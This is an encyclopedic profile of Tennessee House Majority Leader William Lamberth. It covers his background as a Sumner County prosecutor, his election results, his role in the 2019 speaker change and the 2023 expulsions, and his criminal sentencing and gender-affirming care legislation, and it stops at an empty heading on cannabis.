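# William Lamberth: from Sumner County prosecutor to Tennessee House Majority Leader

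## Legal education, work as a prosecutor and election to the House

William Lamberth (born December 5, 1977) is a Republican lawyer who represents part of Sumner County, north-east of Nashville, in the Tennessee House of Representatives. He won the seat in 2012 and has been House Majority Leader, the member who manages the majority party's legislation, since the 2019 session. House Republicans kept him in that post in November 2026 (The Nashville Focal, *Tennessee House GOP Keeps Sexton, Lamberth as Democrats Tap Nashville's Love*, 2026). In 2024 he carried the ELVIS Act through the House. The act protects a person's voice against unauthorised AI copies.

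The House is the larger chamber of the General Assembly, Tennessee's legislature. It has 99 members, against 33 in the Senate, and voters fill every House seat in November of each even-numbered year, after party primaries in August. A candidate must be a US citizen, at least 21, and have lived in the state for three years and in the district for one, according to Ballotpedia's *Tennessee House of Representatives elections, 2012*. Ballotpedia's *William Lamberth* lists a base salary for members of $28,405.96 a year plus a daily allowance. Members living within 50 miles of the Capitol do not get most of that allowance. Republicans have held a large majority throughout Lamberth's time in the House, with 71 seats after his first election, 75 going into the 2026 election and 69 after it.

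Before he became a legislator, Lamberth was an assistant district attorney. Voters in each of Tennessee's 32 judicial districts elect a district attorney general, who heads the office that prosecutes crimes there for the state and appoints assistants to take cases to court. The 18th district covers Sumner County. In the Tennessee Secretary of State's *Oath of Office of William Parker Sewell as Assistant District Attorney General* (2024), a new lawyer in the Sumner office swears to perform the duties of a post to which the district attorney general has "duly appointed" him. The office's work includes theft cases such as the one WBBJ covered in *Former pastor sentenced to 12 years for theft of charitable funds*. Two assistants, neither of them Lamberth, secured felony convictions in the county's criminal court after the former director of a food bank pleaded guilty to stealing more than $60,000.

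### From the farm to law school

Lamberth's family raised hogs, and his relatives grew tobacco and row crops. In a 2023 interview with WPLN News, Nashville's public radio newsroom, he said that going to college "just wasn't something we did". He changed his mind in his senior year at Portland High School, in the north of the county, when he visited the University of Tennessee in Knoxville and the people there seemed to him not very different from himself. He became the first in his family to go to college. He paid for it with scholarships, help from his parents and shifts at Outback Steakhouse and Red Lobster, and graduated in political science in 2001.

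He has made the farm part of his political biography. On the Tennessee House Republican Caucus page *Leader William Lamberth*, he writes that on a farm, as in any small business, nobody stands over the worker, and the bills go unpaid if the work does not get done. He then calls small businesses the backbone of the economy and argues for keeping government out of daily life. William & Mary Law School's *Lamberth '04 Elected to Tennessee State House*, published after his first victory, quotes some of the same sentences from his website at the time.

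Lamberth traces his choice of law to the death of his aunt Lola, whom a drunk driver struck and killed when Lamberth was two. Ray Whitley prosecuted the driver. Lamberth told WPLN News that he looked into law school because such work sounded like "something great", a way to help people through a horrible circumstance and keep a community safe. His age places the death between December 1979 and December 1980, which is consistent with Whitley's career. Whitley joined the Sumner office as an assistant in 1978, and Governor Lamar Alexander appointed him district attorney general two years later, according to the Tennessee District Attorneys General Conference's *Tennessee's Longest-Serving District Attorney To Retire* (2025).

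Lamberth gave this account about twenty years after he made the choice, and he can hardly remember the case himself, so it is a family story that he later connected to his career. He also called it only "one of the reasons". In his caucus biography, he doesn't mention the aunt and says he wanted a law degree as a tool to protect and fight for Tennessee.

He graduated from William & Mary Law School in Williamsburg, Virginia, in 2004. His fellow students elected him president of the Student Bar Association, the student government, in the first election on his public record. Davison Douglas, the school's dean, later recalled that Lamberth had introduced himself in the mail room, and credited him with "substantial political gifts" as a student. The school published these remarks as a tribute in the week of Lamberth's victory, so the student presidency is firmer evidence that he wanted elected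 office before he had a career.

### In Whitley's office

After graduating, Lamberth returned home and in 2005 joined the office of Whitley, who had prosecuted his aunt's killer. (WPLN News calls Whitley a "U.S. District Attorney General", but the post is a state one.) Whitley had by then run the office for about 25 years. He retired on September 1, 2025, as Tennessee's longest-serving district attorney general.

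Little public information exists about Lamberth's own work there. The law school, the legislature and his party caucus have all published biographies of him, but none lists a case he tried, a type of crime he specialised in or a conviction he won. He summarised his work as trying to see justice done in a "firm, but fair way". Public sources show whom he worked for and roughly how long, but not whether he spent those years mainly on violent crime, drugs or drunk driving.

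The date he left is uncertain too. In November 2012 William & Mary Law School wrote that he "has served" as an assistant district attorney since 2005, which suggests that he was still a prosecutor when he won his seat. The Tennessee General Assembly's page from his first term, *Rep. William Lamberth*, lists his occupation only as "Attorney". His caucus biography describes him as "now in private practice", in Gallatin, the county seat, but doesn't give a start date. Ballotpedia lists his profession as "ADA, Sumner County" on a page that also covers his 2026 candidacy, though this entry looks outdated. He most likely worked as a prosecutor for seven years or a little more and moved to private practice around the time he entered the House. He joined the criminal justice committee as soon as he took his seat.

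Assistants in Whitley's office could also rise to district attorney general. Whitley himself had been an assistant before a governor appointed him to the position. When he retired, Governor Bill Lee appointed another assistant, Thomas Dean, to succeed him, the Tennessee Governor's Office announced in *Gov. Lee Announces Key Judicial and Legal Appointments*. But the position was not open for most of Lamberth's career, and he looked to the legislature instead.

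### The 2012 race

By 2012 he had been president of the Sumner County Bar Association and the Gallatin Rotary Club, treasurer of the county Republican Party and chair of the Portland Community Education Foundation. The legislature's biography also lists him as Rotarian of the Year for 2009–2010. County politicians often start in posts like these. They would have made him known to lawyers, business owners and party workers in both Gallatin and Portland, and the treasurer's job put him inside the organisation that would back a candidate.

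Lamberth told WPLN News that "the Republican Party chairman" approached him about running for state office. The article does not name the chairman or specify whether the position was at the county or state level. Lamberth asked his wife, also a lawyer, and she thought he obviously should run. He campaigned on "low taxes, small government, and traditional family values".

Mike McDonald, a Democrat, had held the District 44 seat since 1995. He was a farmer and former community college professor who had served as majority whip in the late 1990s. Cournoyer described him as a champion of conservation in *Tennessee State Rep. McDonald Won't Seek Re-Election*. His hold on the district had weakened. Ballotpedia's *Michael McDonald (Tennessee)* lists no opponent for him in 2008, but in 2010 he beat the Republican Matt Wynne by only 471 votes, 8,594 to 8,123.

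In January 2012 the Republican majority passed new legislative maps, and Governor Bill Haslam signed the House map on January 26. The Chattanooga Times Free Press reported that it was the first redistricting Republicans had led in Tennessee's history, and expected it to shrink the Democratic minority further. In March McDonald announced that he would not run again. The newspaper's *Another Tennessee Democrat decides to leave the House* reported that he was the sixth House Democrat to do so after the new map passed, and that he had been expected to face a serious Republican challenge. McDonald spoke of his family and of opportunities in the private sector, and did not blame the map.

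In April, Hendersonville News' *Local Legislative Races See Competition* (2012) listed Lamberth and the Democrat Steven Glaser as opponents for the open seat. Lamberth was unopposed in the August primary, and on November 6 he beat Glaser by 14,702 votes to 7,214 (67.1% to 32.9%). William & Mary Law School called him the first Republican to win the district since 1972.

The Republican share of the vote rose by more than 18 points in two years, but it is hard to tell from the vote totals how much of that was due to the new map. The race also had no incumbent, and the number of voters grew from about 16,700 to 21,900 in a presidential year. The district was already within reach for Republicans before it was redrawn, since Wynne had come within 471 votes of winning under the old boundaries.

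The area's politics seem to have mattered more than the candidate. Lamberth won District 44 with 67% of the vote, while Republicans won neighboring Districts 40 and 45, which also included parts of Hendersonville, with about 64% and 73%. Republicans went from 64 seats to 71 statewide, but other Democrats held at least three of the seven seats where House Democrats retired (Districts 13, 50 and 53), two of them by fewer than 300 votes. District 44 was among the easier pickups. Lamberth was well placed to win it, but a Republican with a weaker local record would probably have won too.

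### Later elections

No opponent has come close since. In the table below, the figures up to 2024 are from Ballotpedia. Those for 2026 are from two Tennessee Firefly pages that reproduce the state's returns, *Tennessee House District 44* (2026) and *Tennessee House District 44 Republican Primary* (2026). The 2026 figures cover every precinct but predate county certification, so the final totals could differ slightly.

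| Year | Republican primary | Democratic opponent | Lamberth's votes | Opponent's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Unopposed | Steven Glaser | 14,702 (67.1%) | 7,214 |
| 2014 | Unopposed | None | Unopposed | – |
| 2016 | Unopposed | Lloyd Dunn | 18,009 (76.1%) | 5,642 |
| 2018 | Unopposed | Rachel Mackey | 16,398 (70.5%) | 6,868 |
| 2020 | Unopposed | None | 27,015 (100%) | – |
| 2022 | Unopposed | Kesa Fowler | 13,884 (78.1%) | 3,887 |
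| 2024 | Unopposed | Brian Robertson | 27,028 (77.1%) | 8,039 |
| 2026 | Beat Jennifer Janay Barton, 5,250 (78.6%) to 1,433 | Latoya Holcomb | 14,924 (66.4%) | 7,568 |

Lamberth's fundraising grew even when he faced no opponent. He raised $21,200 for his unopposed 2014 campaign and $158,005 for 2016, before he joined the leadership. For 2020, when he was again unopposed, he raised $207,937. He raised $249,510 for 2024 and spent a little over half of it.

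WPLN News reported in 2023 that no Republican had run against Lamberth since his election. Jennifer Janay Barton challenged him in the primary of August 6, 2026, his first contested primary in eight campaigns. She took 21.4% of the vote, and he won by 57 points.

In the general election that followed, Lamberth received his lowest share of the vote yet, slightly below his 2012 share and almost 11 points below his 2024 share. The decline was not limited to Sumner County, as Republicans lost six House seats elsewhere in the state that night. The previous midterm, in 2022, is a fairer comparison than 2024 because turnout drops when there is no presidential race. Lamberth received about 1,000 more votes than in 2022, but the Democratic vote nearly doubled, from 3,887 to 7,568.

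## From committee chairman to majority leader

Lamberth rose in the House through his work on criminal law, which he had practiced as a prosecutor in Sumner County. He joined the criminal justice committee in 2013 and chaired it in the 110th General Assembly of 2017–2018. House committees review bills before the full chamber votes, and the chairman runs the hearings. Ballotpedia also lists him in 2017 as a member of the State Government Committee and the Calendar and Rules Committee, which schedules bills for the floor.

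While Lamberth was chairman, Speaker Beth Harwell, a Nashville Republican, appointed him as one of four legislators on a juvenile justice task force, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus. In 2018 the state's association of recovery court professionals gave an award to him and State Senator Ferrell Haile, also from Sumner County. Recovery courts put defendants with addictions through supervised treatment, so his interests as chairman went beyond punishment.

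### The vote of November 20, 2018

The majority leader's post opened up because Glen Casada, who had held it since November 2016, ran to succeed Harwell as speaker. The State of Tennessee's *Haslam Issues Statement on Rep. Beth Harwell's Nomination for Another Term* (2016) names Ryan Williams of Cookeville as caucus chairman on the same leadership team. Two years later Williams ran for majority leader against Lamberth, who had never held a caucus leadership post.

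Lamberth won with 43 of 73 votes, according to News Talk 94.1's *Sexton Wins Caucus Chairman Race*, which leaves at most 30 for Williams. This was the closest of the day's three main contests. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Tennessee Government Update House Republican Caucus Elections* (2018) recorded 47 votes for Casada in the contest for the speaker's nomination. Cameron Sexton of Crossville took 58 for caucus chairman.

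Sources disagree about when Lamberth became leader because the caucus votes before the term begins. Ballotpedia gives 2018, the year of the vote. WPLN News gives 2019 because the caucus chose him for the 111th General Assembly, which convened on January 8 that year.

### What the majority leader does

The Tennessee House Republican Caucus announced the result in *State Representative William Lamberth Elected Majority Leader By House Republican Caucus*, which called the leader the party's "chief officer" in the House and listed his duties. He speaks for the members only "as authorized". He coordinates the bills that matter most to the caucus and is the chief negotiator on them with the governor's administration and the House Democratic leadership. He also deals with the Senate Republican leader, since a bill has to pass both chambers.

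The leader also advises first-term representatives, appoints a coordinator to organise meetings for them, and directs the caucus's fundraising. This work probably helps him keep the job, because the members he advises and raises money for vote on his post every two years.

He also helps the assistant majority leader oversee administration bills. A governor cannot file legislation, so a member of each chamber has to carry it. The Tennessee Journal's *High-growth counties struggle to find school funding sources* (February 2019) reported that Lamberth and Jack Johnson, the Senate majority leader, would carry bills for the new governor, Bill Lee. As House sponsor, Lamberth files the House version and argues for it in committee and on the floor, while a senator does the same with the matching bill. The ELVIS Act later reached the House this way.

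Lee's office also stopped sending legislators formal letters of objection to their bills, which many had found heavy-handed. Instead, its staff would meet sponsors in person, and legislative leaders would get a weekly list of the bills that worried the governor. Lamberth now had regular notice of Lee's objections, but the two later disagreed openly over sentencing.

The leader can also sponsor his own bills. In the same month, Lamberth and Johnson were promoting a plan to give fast-growing school districts up to $7 million a year each in state sales tax revenue for buildings. They stressed that it was not one of Lee's initiatives. A similar bill had failed the year before, and The Tennessee Journal thought the new version might not have merited a second look if its two sponsors had not been so senior.

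Lamberth compares the job to a quarterback's. He told WPLN News that he helps call the plays and gets the ball to others, and that much of what happens around him is "not necessarily happening because of me". The comparison fits his coordinating work, though the governor has usually designed the administration's bills. It also slightly understates his own work as a legislator, since he filed eight bills for a special session on public safety in 2023.

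The speaker has more formal power than the majority leader. He presides over the House and appoints its committees, as Harwell had appointed Lamberth to the task force. In 2019 Casada let committee chairs stop members from livestreaming meetings, and the Associated Press (2019) reported that he kept a "kill list" of bills to block. One of his subcommittee chairmen, Andy Holt, likened the House to a train and called Casada its engineer. A majority leader has no comparable power over uncooperative members and has to persuade them or bargain with them. The whole House elects the speaker, but only the majority caucus chooses its leader.

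### The change of speaker in 2019

When the session opened in January 2019, Lamberth called Casada "my friend and colleague" and said the House was blessed to have him as speaker, but by late May he was asking Casada to resign.

In early May, as the session ended, the television station NewsChannel 5 published texts by Cade Cothren, the speaker's chief of staff, that contained a racial slur and other insults to Black people, according to the Nashville Scene. The station also suggested that the speaker's office might have submitted false information about a Black activist to get his bond revoked. Casada blamed a technical glitch. The following week The Tennessean, Nashville's daily newspaper, published lewd messages about women that Casada and Cothren had exchanged in 2016. Casada apologised for them.

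After Cothren resigned, Lamberth said in a statement through the Tennessee House Republican Caucus (2019) that he was "incredibly shocked and disappointed". He agreed with the resignation and called the allegations "grave and serious". He did not criticise Casada. Democrats, the legislature's Black caucus and nearly a dozen Republicans called on the speaker to step down before Lamberth took a public position.

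On May 20 House Republicans met for about three hours behind closed doors in a Nashville hotel, with their phones at the back of the room. They voted no confidence in Casada, 45–24, by secret ballot. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Lamberth announced the result and that he and Sexton told reporters there was no immediate way to remove a speaker. Neither man would say how he had voted, according to the Nashville Scene.

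Lamberth then called for Casada to resign and asked Lee to convene a special session by the end of June. Clarksville Now's *Embattled House Speaker Glen Casada announces plans to resign* (2019) reproduced Lamberth's statement, in which he said he had waited so the caucus could meet and deliberate first. He told reporters, referring to Casada's apology, "Sometimes sorry is not enough, depending on what the behavior is."

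His explanation fits a job in which he speaks for members as they authorise him. But other Republicans had been willing to speak sooner, and by waiting, Lamberth also avoided taking a side before he knew which one would win. He followed his caucus on the central question and became more active once it had decided.

Casada announced the next day that he would step down, and later set the date for August 2. NewsChannel 5's *Lawmaker calls for July caucus meeting to select House Speaker nominee* reported that Lamberth called a caucus meeting for July 24 to choose a nominee for speaker. The governor's proclamation, printed in the Cannon Courier's *Gov. Lee calls special session of General Assembly for Aug. 23* (2019), lists the majority leader among those who had asked for the session, which came almost two months after Lamberth's deadline.

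Six Republicans sought the speakership, but Lamberth did not. Sexton won the nomination with 41 votes after four rounds, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Tennessee House Republican Caucus Chairman Cameron Sexton nominated by GOP lawmakers*. Williams, Lamberth's rival from the year before, dropped out during the contest. On August 23 the House elected Sexton 94–0. Republicans chose Jeremy Faison to replace him as caucus chairman, according to TSCPA's *State Legislature Holds Special Session*. Lamberth remained majority leader because he held that post from the caucus, not from Casada.

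The agreement over Sexton did not last the day. John Ray Clemmons, a Nashville Democrat, tried to introduce a resolution condemning neo-Nazis and white supremacy after the mass shooting in El Paso, and continued after the clerk ruled it out of order. Osborne's *Special called General Assembly session marred by partisan rancor* describes Lamberth as visibly angry. Lamberth replied that the House had already condemned all hate groups that year, and accused Clemmons of singling out only some of them. Democrats also moved to expel David Byrd, a Republican whom three women had accused of sexual misconduct about 30 years earlier, when he was their high school coach. The House took no action.

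### The expulsions of April 2023

On March 27, 2023, an attacker killed three children and three adults at the Covenant School, a private Christian school in Nashville. Three days later, hundreds of demonstrators filled the Capitol to demand gun control. Three Democrats, Justin Jones of Nashville, Justin Pearson of Memphis and Gloria Johnson of Knoxville, walked to the front of the House chamber without the speaker's recognition and chanted with the crowd in the galleries. Jones and Pearson used a bullhorn, but Johnson did not, and she denied shouting.

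All three conceded they had broken a rule but disputed how much they had disrupted proceedings. Sexton said they "took away the voice of this chamber for 45 minutes", while Pearson said the House was in recess for most of that time.

Republicans filed a resolution to expel each of them. Tennessee's constitution allows the House to punish members for disorderly behavior and to expel them by a two-thirds vote, or 66 of its 99 members. Lamberth did not sponsor the resolutions, but he supported them and defended the outcome as leader.

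| Member | For expulsion | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justin Jones | 72 | 25 | Expelled |
| Justin Pearson | 69 | 26 | Expelled |
| Gloria Johnson | 65 | 30 | Kept her seat by one vote |

Republicans first argued that the protest had breached decorum. Jody Barrett, who voted to expel the two men but not Johnson, said in KUNC's *Tennessee GOP Rep. Barrett on why he voted to expel two colleagues* (2023) that all three had broken House rules by taking over the floor during a session. Republican leaders added that not expelling the members would set a precedent for tolerating such protests. Gino Bulso, one of the sponsors, called the protest a mutiny and said Jones had shown no remorse.

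Lamberth alleged more than a breach of decorum. He claimed that Jones and Pearson had been trying to incite a riot, while Johnson was more subdued, according to Kruesi and Mattise (2023) in *Accusations of racism and ‘assault on democracy’ follow expulsion*. The undisputed facts support a charge of disorder much better than one of riot. The resolutions accused the three of bringing "disorder and dishonor" to the House.

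His distinction between the members was also a response to the accusation of racism. Jones and Pearson are Black. Johnson, who is white, told reporters that the different result "might have to do with the color of our skin". Lamberth responded, "Our members literally didn't look at the ethnicity of the members up for expulsion."

He could not know what every colleague had considered. Still, the bullhorn gave Republicans a reason unrelated to race for splitting their votes, and some of them cited Johnson's smaller role. Most of the caucus also voted to expel her. A handful of members produced the unequal result, and the vote totals cannot show whether race influenced those members.

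Democrats objected first to the size of the penalty. Pearson argued that House rules prescribe censure, a formal reprimand, for a breach of decorum. Johnson's lawyer, the former representative John Mark Windle, said the House had reserved expulsion for bribery, sexual offenses and felonies. Chappell (2023) showed in *Tennessee House votes to expel 2 of 3 Democratic members* that the modern cases support Windle's claim. The House expelled Robert Fisher in 1980 after his conviction for seeking a bribe, and Jeremy Durham in 2016 over numerous allegations of sexual misconduct. Both votes had wide bipartisan support. In *'Undemocratic': Tennessee legislature expels 2 lawmakers over gun violence protest*, Su (2023) called the 2023 votes the first partisan expulsion in the state's modern history.

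Byrd's case made expulsion harder to defend. Republicans had declined to expel him partly because voters re-elected him as the allegations surfaced. The cases differ because voters had not yet had a chance to judge the three members' protest on the House floor. But that could equally have been a reason to censure them and leave any further judgment to voters at the next election.

The Democrats' other objection was that the expulsions left people in the two districts without representation. Jones told NPR's *Morning Edition* that his expulsion had silenced 78,000 people in one of the state's most diverse districts (Michigan Public, 2023). Mattise put the number of voters without a representative in the two majority-Black districts at about 140,000. Lamberth's remarks about conduct did not address this objection. A censure would have punished the members without leaving their constituents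 unrepresented.

Both vacancies lasted less than a week. The county's legislative body can fill an empty seat until a special election, and Nashville's council voted 36–0 on April 10 to reappoint Jones. Two days later, Shelby County's commissioners voted 7–0 to reappoint Pearson. Both men won their special elections that August, and the state constitution bars the House from expelling a member twice for the same offense. The expulsions brought both men national attention, including a visit from Vice President Kamala Harris.

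Lamberth paid no visible price at home when he next faced voters in 2024.

### The 2026 leadership vote

In November 2026, after losing six seats to Democrats in Memphis, Murfreesboro and Knoxville, House Republicans unanimously nominated Sexton for a fourth term as speaker and kept Lamberth as majority leader, though they chose a new caucus chairman, Tim Hicks. *Tennessee House Republicans stick with top leaders* (Stockard, 2026) described the choice as maintaining the status quo.

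The caucus still has 69 members, three more than a two-thirds vote requires. In 2023 seven Republicans voted against expelling Johnson, but the resolution came within one vote of passing. Four defections would now defeat a party-line expulsion.

Lamberth will face Pearson as the Democratic whip, The Nashville Focal reported, and he will work with a new governor, Marsha Blackburn. Lamberth needs no further vote, but Sexton's nomination goes to the full House when it convenes on January 12, 2027.

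## Main legislative priorities before the ELVIS Act

As majority leader, Lamberth repeatedly worked on criminal law. In January 2022 he proposed a new sentencing system for Tennessee felonies. The legislature passed a different, harsher law that April, with his support and over Governor Lee's objections.

### The January 2022 proposal

Tennessee prison sentences have long been a poor guide to the time prisoners would serve. According to WPLN's *Tennessee lawmakers could make big changes to criminal sentences in 2022*, prisoners became eligible for release after serving a percentage of their sentence set by law, which could be as low as 20%. They could shorten their time further with credits for good behavior and completing programs.

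Lamberth set out his alternative in a newspaper column. He wanted to "preserve the judge's discretion" while narrowing sentence ranges to reflect "current state averages for most felony offenses", according to the Nashville Scene. He would phase out parole. The Department of Correction would instead assess each prisoner's risks and decide how to supervise that person after the full sentence. For the most serious crimes, including murder, rape and sex trafficking, he would end early release.

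Lamberth argued that victims should know exactly how long an offender would be in prison, and that officials could plan better for a release date they knew in advance. He also told the Nashville Scene that the state should look at what had driven a person to crime, such as addiction, mental illness or poverty.

The effect on prison time would have depended on which averages he meant. If the new ranges had matched the time people actually served, judges would have announced shorter sentences and most prisoners would have served about as much time as before.

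### The law that passed

The legislature raised the share of each sentence that prisoners must serve, without changing the sentence ranges. Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 988*, people who commit any of eight crimes on or after July 1, 2022 must serve 100% of their sentence. The eight include attempted first-degree murder, second-degree murder, carjacking and especially aggravated burglary. These prisoners can use credits to earn privileges or a lower security level, but not to shorten their sentences.

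For a longer list of crimes, including aggravated assault, aggravated robbery and a third serious drug-dealing conviction, credits for completing programs can bring parole forward to 85% of the sentence. The sentence still runs to its original end date, and a person who breaks parole conditions may have to serve the rest in prison. The state therefore kept parole for these crimes, although Lamberth had wanted to phase it out.

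Take a ten-year sentence for carjacking. Under the old rules the prisoner became eligible for release after seven and a half years, or after six with the maximum credits. The prisoner now serves all ten. For aggravated robbery with a deadly weapon, the earliest release date on a ten-year sentence moved from seven years to eight and a half. The Tennessee Courts' *Release Eligibility Table* (2026) shows how much the change varied between crimes:

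| Crime | Share served before July 2022 (with maximum credits) | Share served now (with maximum credits) |
|---|---|---|
| Second-degree murder | 100% (85%) | 100% (no reduction) |
| Aggravated robbery with a deadly weapon | 85% (70%) | 100% (85%) |
| Carjacking | 75% (60%) | 100% (no reduction) |
| Aggravated vehicular homicide | 60% (45%) | 100% (no reduction) |

### Lamberth's part in it

Lamberth was a cosponsor of the truth in sentencing bill, though WPLN News's 2023 profile lists it among the bills he sponsored. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* lists him first among 35 House cosponsors, all Republicans. Speaker Sexton was the only representative named on the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 2656* when it was filed, and he argued for it on the floor. Randy McNally, the Senate speaker, became the lead sponsor in the other chamber.

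Lamberth's own plan seems to have failed. Matthew Charles, a former federal prisoner who works for the sentencing reform group FAMM, opposed both Lamberth's and Sexton's proposals in a newspaper column and treated them as separate bills. That June, Consiglio-Young and Baldwin (2022) credited the new law to McNally and Sexton in *Legislative Update*, a briefing for judges, and listed "Complete Truth-in-Sentencing" among the bills that did not pass. They did not name that bill's sponsor, but the title fits Lamberth's plan.

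Lamberth still spoke in favor of Sexton's bill, calling it "guaranteed to make this state safer", WPLN reported. He voted for it when the House passed it 86–9 on April 21, and the Senate passed it 20–7. Most House Democrats also voted for it, according to the Daily Memphian's *‘Truth in sentencing’ becomes law without governor’s signature* (2022).

In 2021, Lamberth was House sponsor of two of Governor Bill Lee's criminal justice bills, the Alternatives to Incarceration Act and the Reentry Success Act. The first capped probation at eight years for a single conviction and limited judges' power to revoke it over one technical violation, according to *Legislative Update* (Consiglio-Young and Baldwin, 2021). A year later, Lamberth sponsored a law that undid part of this reform by letting judges revoke misdemeanor probation over one technical violation.

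### The dispute with Lee

Lee let the bill become law without his signature. A veto would probably have failed, since Tennessee legislators can override one with a simple majority in each chamber. Before the vote, Lee had won the 85% rule for some of the crimes that would otherwise have required the full term.

Supporters made two separate arguments. One, which Lamberth made in his column, was certainty for victims. A law can also provide some certainty without lengthening prison terms. The same legislature passed another of Sexton's bills, the Transparency in Sentencing for Victims Act, which makes judges estimate at sentencing how long a defendant will serve before becoming eligible for release. An estimate is less certain than a fixed date, but it costs little.

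The other argument was safety. After Lee refused to sign, Sexton said that keeping violent criminals in prison longer "means less crime and fewer victims", and that the state could build more prisons if it needed them. Andy Rainer, whose son Drew was killed in Memphis in 2021, told legislators that the man responsible should have been in prison at the time. A prisoner cannot commit crimes against the public while locked up, so Rainer's point does not depend on deterrence.

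Lee had given his reasons in a letter to the two speakers, writing that "data does not support the basic premise of the legislation". He predicted more victims, more reoffending and overcrowded prisons, at a higher cost to taxpayers. David Raybin, a lawyer who helped write a similar law that Tennessee tried in the 1980s, told a committee he regretted it because prison overcrowding, riots and federal oversight had followed.

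Critics worried mainly about incentives. Tony Parker, a former state correction commissioner, noted that 95% of prisoners eventually go home and said officers need to be able to offer rewards to get them ready. *Tennessee's truth in sentencing bills would discourage rehabilitation*, by Charles, cites evidence from other states. After Arizona ended parole and time credits in 1993, prison rule violations rose by 50% and the reoffending rate by 7.7 percentage points. Georgia limited parole in 1998 and had a smaller rise in both. Charles was campaigning against the bills, and before-and-after figures cannot exclude other causes. The final law kept some of the incentive for crimes under the 85% rule, so his warning applies best to the eight crimes that allow no sentence reduction.

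### The study Sexton cited

Sexton defended the law by citing a 2020 U.S. Sentencing Commission study. He said it showed that stronger sentencing reduces crime and reoffending after release, according to NewsChannel 5's *'I stand with victims'*.

Cotter (2020), in *Length of Incarceration and Recidivism*, followed 25,431 federal offenders released in 2005 and recorded whether police arrested them again within eight years. Cotter compared people who had served longer terms with similar people who had served less. In the strictest versions, each pair matched on sex, race, criminal history and type of offense, among other things, and their ages at release differed by no more than a year. The results depended on the length of the term:

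| Time in prison | Difference from similar people who served less |
|---|---|
| 60 months or less | No statistically significant effect |
| More than 60 and up to 120 months | About 17% less likely to reoffend, in two of three models |
| More than 120 months | About 30% less likely in two models, 45% in the third |

Sentencing Resource Counsel (2020), who work for federal public defenders, pointed out that these percentages describe odds. If half of a comparison group is arrested again, the odds are one to one. If the odds are 30% lower, the rearrest rate is about 41%, not the 35% a reader would expect after mistaking the figure for a fall in the rate itself.

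The finding has some support. The Commission repeated the study with people released in 2010 and again found lower odds of reoffending among those who had served more than 60 months, and odds about 29% lower among those who had served more than 120, according to NCJA's *Offenders serving over five years in prison less likely to recidivate*.

The study is still weak evidence for Tennessee's law. The carjacker in the example used to serve between 72 and 90 months and now serves 120. All those terms fall in the study's middle group, so it did not test that increase directly. It covered federal prisoners, while the Tennessee law mostly concerns violent crimes under state law. It also measured only reoffending after release, so it cannot show whether longer sentences deter other people or how many crimes the extra years in prison prevent. Sexton had some evidence for his claim about recidivism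 at the longest terms, but the study did not show that the law would reduce crime overall. Lee's prediction of more crime also went beyond the evidence, since Cotter found no statistically significant increase in reoffending at any sentence length.

### Costs and results so far

Estimates of the cost differed widely. The Chattanooga Times Free Press reported that legislative analysts expected $40.9 million a year and that some critics expected $90 million. WPLN reported that the correction department expected annual costs to be $96 million higher after a decade, a figure it had earlier rounded to about $100 million. But the Daily Memphian described the same $96 million as a total over ten years, for the bill as it stood before Lee's concessions softened it.

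The official estimate for the final version is lower. The Tennessee General Assembly Fiscal Review Committee's *Fiscal Memorandum* (2022) forecast a cost of $11,600 in the first year, because people sentenced under the new rules would have been in prison then anyway. The cost rises to $12 million in the third year and $25.4 million in the tenth. At the committee's rate of $51.36 a day for a state prison, $25.4 million would pay to hold roughly 1,350 more prisoners for a year. The estimate excludes construction costs, and state prisons were already more than 90% full. Opponents led by the ACLU of Tennessee (2022) told Lee that the correction department disputed the committee's numbers.

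Data since July 2022 cannot settle the argument yet. In MLK50's *Tennessee's prison population grows as violent crime drops steeply* (2023), Dawn Harrington of the prisoners' advocacy group Free Hearts named the law as one cause of the prison population's growth. But the number of inmates had started growing again in the 2022 fiscal year, which ended the day before the law took effect, according to the Sycamore Institute's *Budgeting for Incarceration in Tennessee* (2024). The law can have contributed very little by 2023 because it applies only to crimes committed after it took effect. For the same reason, supporters cannot credit it with much of the fall in violent crime.

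ThinkTennessee's *Criminal Justice in Tennessee* (2026) found that the share of adults in prison fell steadily between 2019 and 2024, though the combined rate for jails and prisons had risen slightly since 2022. Under the old rules, a carjacker who began a ten-year term in July 2022 could have left prison in mid-2028 at the earliest, so the law will not have lengthened that person's time in prison before then. Its effect on reoffending will take years longer to measure.

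### The ban on gender-affirming care for minors

In 2023, Lamberth sponsored House Bill 1, and Jack Johnson, the Senate majority leader, sponsored the matching Senate bill. The legislation became Public Chapter 1 of that year. The law bars health care providers from giving minors puberty blockers, hormones or surgery to help them live as a gender different from their sex or to treat gender dysphoria, the distress from that mismatch. Doctors may still prescribe the same drugs to minors for other conditions, such as puberty that begins too early. The state can seek a civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation, and patients can sue. Minors already in treatment had until March 31, 2024, to stop.

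Republican leaders promised the bill in autumn 2022, after conservative commentators publicised the transgender clinic at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Lamberth argued that the treatments could do permanent harm to children too young to judge the consequences. He said these children needed mental health care, love and support while they grew up. The House passed the bill 77–16.

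Three families and a Memphis doctor sued. The parents said treatment had relieved their children's distress and that the state was overriding a medical decision they had made with their doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Medical Association and the Endocrine Society opposed bans of this kind and considered the treatments appropriate for some adolescents. Tennessee answered that health authorities in England, Sweden and Finland had reviewed the research, found it weak and restricted the treatments. Weak evidence is a reason for caution, but some of those countries kept treatment available in research or exceptional cases.

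The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three on June 18, 2025, in *United States v. Skrmetti*. The central issue was how strictly judges should review it. A law that treats people differently by sex needs a strong justification, while most other laws need only a rational basis. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Tennessee had drawn its lines by age and medical use, since the law bars all minors from taking the drugs for gender dysphoria but lets minors of both sexes take them for other conditions. The law therefore needed only a rational basis, and the state's concerns about risk and uncertain evidence were enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ban cannot be applied without knowing a patient's sex, since a teenage boy may take testosterone to develop a more typically male body but a transgender boy may not.

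The majority did not decide whether laws that discriminate against transgender people in general need a stronger justification. The Court had also declined to hear the parents' claim to a right to choose their children's treatment, and the ban on surgery was not before it. The justices left legislators to judge whether the treatments are harmful or ineffective, so Lamberth's law stands in Tennessee and other states remain free to allow the care.

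### Cannabis and hemp

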